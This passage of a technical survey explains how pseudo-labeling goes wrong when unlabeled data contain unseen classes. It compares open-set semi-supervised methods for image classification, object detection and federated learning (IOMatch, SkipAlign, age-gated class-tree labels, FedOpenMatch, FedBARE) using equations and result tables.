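An "unknown" target allows a new mistake, in which a sample from a known class is labeled "unknown". Suppose IOMatch's one-vs-all classifiers reject a horse photographed from behind, and its target becomes 0.7 "unknown". Training on that target makes the model more likely to treat similar horses as unknown, and more of them may get the same target later. This is the same feedback loop as before, with "unknown" in place of "bird". Labeled horses correct this only to the extent that they resemble the difficult ones, and the labeled set has no "unknown" examples to show where that class ends.

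OpenMatch makes such mistakes on CIFAR-10, where its open-set accuracy of 14.4% is almost exactly one seventh, the score a model gets by calling every test image "unknown". Han and colleagues see a milder form in their own method, whose accuracy was lowest when animals and vehicles each made up half the pool and recovered when only vehicles were left. They suggest that rebalanced pseudo-labeling pulls doubtful images toward the seen classes while clustering pulls them toward the extra classes, and that this causes the most errors when the pool is evenly mixed.

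Li and colleagues reply that IOMatch recomputes the target at every step and never drops the image. A rejected horse image keeps training the shared features, and as they improve, the one-vs-all classifiers can start to accept it. Stronger support for this reply comes from their run without unseen classes in the pool. Every "unknown" target in that run was an error, yet IOMatch scored ten points above FixMatch with four labels per class and half a point above it with 25. The errors evidently did not cancel the benefit of using more images.

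SkipAlign avoids the decision for doubtful images. It keeps one average feature vector, a prototype, for each seen class, and pulls an unlabeled image toward a prototype only if the softmax classifier and the one-vs-all detector are both confident. For an image with features $f$ and predicted class $\hat k$ the loss is

$$-\Phi\,\frac{\mathrm{sim}(f,\mu_{\hat k})}{T} + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(f,\mu_j)}{T}\right)$$

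where $\mu_j$ is the prototype of class $j$, $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine similarity and $T$ a constant. $\Phi$ is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. With $\Phi = 0$ only the second term remains, which pushes the image away from all prototypes and hardest from the nearest one. An airplane thus stays clear of every animal class without having to join any other group.

A hard-to-classify horse image, though, is probably nearest to the horse prototype. The paper's plot of the feature space shows some of these uncertain seen-class images near their own clusters but mixed with unseen-class images. The overall harm looks small. With 25 labels per class, SkipAlign was 1.2 points behind IOMatch on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points ahead on CIFAR-100 with 80 seen classes.

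Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, do nearly the opposite and draw doubtful images to a common center, with the seen classes spread evenly around it. They replace softmax confidence with a measure of evidence. The classifier outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of $C$ classes, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}(e_c+1)}$$

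With six classes and no evidence for any of them, $u$ is 1. Total evidence of 24 lowers it to 0.2. An airplane image can therefore have low evidence for every animal class, which softmax can't represent. Yuan and colleagues report gains of up to 3.25 points over earlier methods on pools whose classes also differ in frequency. The objection applies to the center as much as to an "unknown" class, and seen classes that are rare in the pool seem most vulnerable to it. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to images of these rare classes, but that helps only if the image has first received a seen-class label.

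### Labels at a higher level

A more general label can be correct for both a hard-to-recognize horse and an animal from an unseen class. In 2026, Wallin and colleagues proposed class-tree labels, which need a total probability of 0.95 across the classes they cover. If the model gives a donkey, an unseen class, 0.50 for "horse", 0.28 for "deer" and 0.18 for "some other hoofed animal", none of these reaches 0.95 alone, but they add up to 0.96, so its label is "hoofed animal". A horse photographed from behind might well get the same probabilities, and the label would be correct for it too.

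They chose this design after finding that confidence is a poor guide to whether a prediction of "some other hoofed animal" is right, because images of unseen classes are hard to distinguish from seen-class images the model is unsure about. In 59.2% of such predictions, however, the model had chosen the correct node of the tree or one above it, so a label that covers everything below the chosen node is correct for all of them.

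Wrong labels, such as "horse" for the donkey, tend to appear late in training. Wallin and colleagues therefore stop assigning new labels at each node of the tree after a while, a technique they call age-gating.

1. For every node, count how many images receive its label for the first time in each epoch.
2. Find the first peak in these counts.
3. When the count falls below 1% of the peak, stop giving that label to new images.

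An image assigned to "horse" too late keeps only the broader label "hoofed animal" and is still used to train the part of the model that separates the broader groups. In a run on iNaturalist19 wildlife photographs with ten labels per class, suitable settings let through about 80% of all label assignments but only about 10% of the wrong ones. Age-gating must also block some correct labels, probably those of difficult seen-class images that the model has only just learned to recognize. These images lose their specific label but don't gain a false one.

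Wallin and colleagues measure errors by the number of steps in the tree between the predicted and the true node, averaged so that all classes count equally. With ten labels per class on iNaturalist19, a model trained on the labeled images alone was off by 0.82 steps on seen classes and 0.84 on unseen ones. Pseudo-labels for single nodes raised the error on unseen classes to 0.94, while the full method lowered it to 0.73 and barely changed the error on seen classes, at 0.81. The error on seen classes fell noticeably only with more labels, from 0.71 to 0.64 at 50 per class.

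Perfect general labels would reduce error much more. In a run where every unlabeled image had its correct label in the tree, the error on seen classes was 0.58. It was 0.72 for a model trained with labels for all seen-class images but without the unseen-class images. The training procedures also differ, so not all of that gap is due to the unseen classes.

The method needs a tree whose groups can be recognized in the images, and it helps most when the unseen classes are close to the seen ones. The only correct node for an airplane in a pool of animals is the root, which covers every class and so teaches the model nothing about airplanes.

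## The same errors in object detection and federated learning

The methods so far classify whole images and train in one place, where labeled images are always available. An object detector instead draws boxes around the objects in an image and classifies each one. In federated learning, many devices or institutions (the clients) train on private data, and a server averages their models. The table shows how these differences change the feedback loop.

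| | Image classification | Object detection | Federated learning, labels at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a pseudo-label | an image | a box | an image |
| Correct answer for an unseen class | none, unless the method adds one | "background" | none, unless the method adds one |
| Source of the pseudo-labels | usually the model in training | a running average of that model | the averaged model, often once per round |
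| Labeled data in each training step | yes | yes | not at the clients |

### Unknown objects in self-trained detectors

Self-trained detectors usually consist of a teacher and a student. As in FixMatch, the teacher's confident boxes on a weakly augmented copy of an image become pseudo-labels for the student, which trains on a strongly augmented copy. As in Mean Teacher, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so whatever the student learns reaches the teacher a little later.

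*Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) traces this loop in Unbiased Teacher, a standard method of this kind. In one example, a detector trained to recognize birds but not fish confidently boxes a fish as "bird". The student learns from that box, and the change carries over to the teacher, which then boxes more unseen objects. The share of unseen objects that the detector classified as seen classes kept rising during training, which the paper calls semantic expansion. The loop predicts this rise, although a detector that only grew more confident would produce a similar curve.

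Their test data come from COCO, about 117,000 photographs with boxes for 80 classes, of which they treated 20, 40 or 60 as seen. Many of the photographs show seen and unseen objects together. A filter that rejected a whole image because of an unseen fish would also discard the seen bird next to it, so a detector's filter has to judge each box separately.

Removing a box also affects training differently from removing an image. In image classification, the model learns nothing from a rejected airplane. In Faster R-CNN, the detector in these experiments, a region that matches no box counts as background during training. When the filter deletes the "bird" box around the fish, the student correctly learns that the fish is background. But when the filter wrongly rejects a real bird, the student learns to treat that bird as background, so wrong rejections do more harm than in image classification.

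The detector doesn't already know this about fish because Liu, Ma and colleagues drew the labeled images only from photographs without unseen objects.

The first attempt to recognize unseen objects added a branch to the detector. Training on pseudo-labels made the branch worse at recognizing them, and the branch made the detector less accurate. The second attempt used a separate network, DINO, which had learned its features from unlabeled photographs. DINO was fine-tuned on patches cut from the labeled boxes, with background patches standing in for unseen objects, and then frozen. With 20 seen classes, it reached an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 78.7% for the best branch.

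Like USE's one-time filter, the frozen network can neither reinforce its mistakes nor correct them. *Online Open-set Semi-supervised Object Detection with Dual Competing Head* (2023) criticizes this approach because the network is trained only on labeled data.

The table gives mean average precision over the seen classes with 4,000 labeled images. Average precision combines the share of a class's objects that the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. The maximum is 100.

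| Seen/unseen classes | Labeled-only | Unbiased Teacher | With the DINO filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/60 | 16.89 | 18.37 | 23.43 |
| 40/40 | 15.98 | 20.28 | 22.91 |
| 60/20 | 16.64 | 23.09 | 24.89 |

Unlabeled data helped less when fewer classes were seen. This doesn't prove that unseen objects do harm, because a pool with fewer seen classes also has fewer useful objects. The gain from filtering is better evidence because both methods used the same pool. Filtering added 5.1 points with 60 unseen classes and 1.8 points with 20 unseen classes, although the results for 20 seen classes varied by about 2 points between runs.

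With all of COCO as the labeled set and 1.7 million unlabeled photographs from OpenImages, the effects were smaller. The labeled-only baseline reached 40.90, Unbiased Teacher 41.81 and the filtered version 43.14. The unfiltered pool helped even though most of the 601 OpenImages classes aren't in COCO. One reason may be that COCO photographs contain many objects outside the 80 COCO classes, so the detector had already learned to treat many of them as background.

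### Aerial images and a filter that moves with the model

*Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Uncurated Unlabeled Data for Remote Sensing Images* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows the harm more clearly, because each step adds images to the pool without removing any. The study splits the 20 classes of DIOR, a dataset of aerial photographs, into ten seen and ten unseen, and labels 3,000 images. The table shows average precision on the harder of the paper's two splits. The unseen-class share is the fraction of objects in the unlabeled images that belong to unseen classes, calculated from the paper's object counts.

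| Unlabeled images | Unseen-class share | Unbiased Teacher | With their filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (labeled-only) | – | 35.6 | – |
| seen objects only | 0% | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| plus images with both kinds | 42% | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| plus images with unseen objects only | 75% | 34.5 | 42.7 |

The last step adds no seen objects, and it pushed Unbiased Teacher below the labeled-only baseline. The filtered version gained 1.2 points from the same images. If the filter removes most boxes from those images, the detector mainly learns from them what background looks like, so the gain fits the explanation above. On the other split, where unseen objects made up about 55% of the unlabeled objects, Unbiased Teacher stayed above the baseline (38.2 against 35.1).

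On the harder split, a higher confidence threshold raised the result on the full pool only from 34.5 to 35.2. Liu, Xu and colleagues' filter compares features instead.

1. For each seen class, a queue holds the feature vectors of the 100 most recent labeled objects.
2. When the teacher boxes an object as class $c$, the filter finds the five entries in that class's queue most similar to it. The object's score is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to them.
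3. The filter applies the same calculation to the entries in the queue, each against the others, and computes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of their scores.
4. It rejects the box if its score exceeds $\mu_c + \beta\sigma_c$, where $\beta$ rises from 1 to 2 during training.

Suppose labeled vehicles have an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A ship boxed as "vehicle" with a score of 0.28 fails the first cutoff of 0.25 but would pass the final one of 0.30. Loosening the cutoff did slightly better here than a fixed $\beta$ of 1 (42.7 against 41.9), although it seems risky because Wallin and colleagues found that wrong labels tend to arrive late.

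Freezing the queues after the initial training lowered the score by five points, because the detector's features kept changing while the stored ones did not. DINO avoids this problem because it compares objects using its own frozen features. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that DINO suits aerial images poorly because it was trained on ordinary photographs and needs patches of a fixed size. On the full pool, DINO scored only 1.2 points below their filter, but it slowed training considerably more.

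### How one client's errors reach the others

In most of the federated studies below, the server holds a small labeled set and the clients hold only unlabeled data, because clients such as hospitals or phone users may be unable to label their images. A typical round runs as follows.

1. The server sends its current model to a few randomly chosen clients.
2. Each client pseudo-labels its own images with that model and trains on them for several epochs.
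3. The server averages the returned models.
4. The server trains the average on its labeled images and starts the next round.

In this way, an unseen class at one client can change the labels at another. Suppose four of ten equally large clients hold trucks that the model labels "cat", and training on them raises the "cat" score by 0.5 at each, so the average across all ten rises by 0.2. At a fifth client, a ship whose "cat" probability was 0.94 now reaches 0.95 and enters training, although that client never held a truck. Training on the server's labeled animal images may undo some of the shift, but the clients have no labeled images to counteract it while they train.

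Clients without labels also can't use remedies such as Fix-A-Step and Geometric Gradient Rectification, which compare the gradient from unlabeled data with the gradient from labeled data at every step.

*FedUDG* (2026) notes that clients with labels can use them to calibrate their thresholds, which corrects some of their errors. Averaging still treats unseen classes unequally. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, whose open-world network has outputs for unseen classes, argue that the network learns a class faster when several clients have it than when only one does, because the clients' updates reinforce each other. However, these extra outputs have no fixed meaning, so one client may assign airplanes to the sixth output and another to the eighth, and averaging then mixes the two outputs' meanings. But the "cat" output means the same thing at every client, so false "cat" labels from different clients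 add up.

### A collapse that the peak accuracy hides

*FedBARE* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors on CIFAR-10 with the usual six animal classes as seen and four vehicle classes as unseen, 40 labels per animal class at the server, and 100 clients. In one run, right after the server had trained the model on the labeled images, the model would have confidently given an animal label, often "cat", to 89% of the vehicles in the clients' pools. Only 61% of the animals would have received a correct label. Unseen-class images therefore pile up on one seen class in federated learning as they do in ordinary self-training, and a round of training on correct labels at the server doesn't remove the problem.

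They also ran SemiFL, a federated method that assumes the labeled and unlabeled data have the same classes, with and without the vehicles in the clients' pools. The table shows percent accuracy on the animals.

| Clients' pools | Highest during training | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| animals only | 73.3 | 64.4 |
| animals and vehicles | 73.1 | 16.7 |

A model that gives every image the same animal label scores 16.7%. By then, the second model accepted every pseudo-label. A study that reported only the best checkpoint would have found a difference of 0.2 points between the two models. This comparison covers a single pair of runs, but SemiFL also finished at 16.7% in all six runs where the researchers spread the classes most unevenly across clients. SemiFL never collapsed on CIFAR-100.

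FixMatch, adapted to the same setup, failed less visibly. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy followed a similar curve whether or not the unlabeled data contained unseen classes. But its confidence became steadily worse at separating seen from unseen classes when the unlabeled data contained unseen classes, and improved when they did not.

### FedOpenMatch

*FedOpenMatch* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to define the problem in which the clients' data include classes that are missing from the server's labels. Its method adds one-vs-all detectors to the classifier, as OpenMatch does, and makes three changes.

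- **Gradient stop.** The detector's loss doesn't change the shared features, so the detector can't interfere with the classifier through them.
- **Logit adjustment.** An adjustment to the binary classifiers' scores offsets the surplus of "no" examples, which BDMatch also has to correct.
- **Logit consistency.** The model learns to give two altered copies of an image the same raw scores instead of the same probabilities.

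Each client labels its images once per round with the server's model and keeps those labels fixed, so its own training can't change them until the next round. The classifier trains on the images that pass the same two checks as in OpenMatch.

According to Papernotes' summary of *FedOpenMatch*, open-set accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80 seen classes rose from 34.8% to 39.5% with the gradient stop, to 43.7% with the logit adjustment and to 48.4% with the consistency loss.

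Choi and colleagues found that the detector, which still trains on its own decisions at the clients, can fail completely. With 55 seen CIFAR-100 classes and the most uneven spread, the detector's AUROC ended at 50.0% in all three runs. The scores had grown so large that every test image got the same probability of being unseen. Accuracy on the seen classes was still 59.3%.

### FedBARE

FedBARE leaves the detector's pseudo-labels out of client training and adds two losses at the server, both of which use only the labeled images. The first targets the shift toward "cat". For each output $k$, let $b_k$ be its average score on labeled images of the other classes, with every class counting equally. The loss is

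$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b_1, \dots, b_K)}{V + \epsilon}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the $K$ averages, $V$ the variance of all scores in the batch and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If the "cat" output averages 2.0 on images of other animals and the "dog" and "horse" outputs average 0.5, the numerator is 0.5, and training pushes the three toward each other. An output that scores everything too high also does so on labeled animals, so the server can detect the shift without ever seeing a vehicle.

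A model could satisfy the loss without changing its predictions, because adding the same number to all of an image's scores changes the $b_k$ but not the probabilities. Choi and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first subtracts each image's average score, and it reduced the false labels too.

The second loss gives the detector more negative examples. In the labeled images, the horse classifier's only negative examples are deer, dogs and other known animals, and an airplane may differ from horses in directions that none of them cover. FedBARE creates artificial feature vectors in all directions around the average horse feature vector, slightly farther away than the nearest other class, and trains the horse classifier to reject them. It also creates positive examples along the directions in which real horses vary, so that the classifier doesn't become too strict.

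The table shows the effect of the two losses on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels per class and the most uneven spread. Values are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Server training | Vehicles with an animal label | Correct pseudo-labels | Seen-class accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new losses | 70.7 | 45.0 | 66.6 | 75.8 |
| With score balancing | 27.2 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| With both | 21.9 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 84.0 |

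The share of vehicles with a false label fell by almost 50 points and AUROC rose by 8, but accuracy rose by only 3, not much more than the variation between runs. As in ordinary self-training, false labels on unseen classes seem to damage the model's ability to recognize those classes more than its accuracy on the seen ones. Score balancing by itself also lost some correct labels, but the second loss recovered most of them.

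Across 12 CIFAR settings, FedBARE beat FedOpenMatch by an average of 6.1 points in accuracy and 22.0 in AUROC. Its two new losses don't account for all of that lead. In the setting above, FedBARE's client training without them reached an AUROC of 75.8%, compared with 52.2% for FedOpenMatch.

A competing group ran the comparison on its own data splits. But in the original FedOpenMatch settings, the group's version of FedOpenMatch matched or beat the published accuracy in nearly every case, so a faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. The strongest rival to FedBARE was SSB, which Choi and colleagues adapted to federated learning. When classes were evenly spread across clients, SSB had a slightly higher AUROC than FedBARE on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels per class (91.7% against 90.0%). FedBARE led clearly only when clients held different classes.
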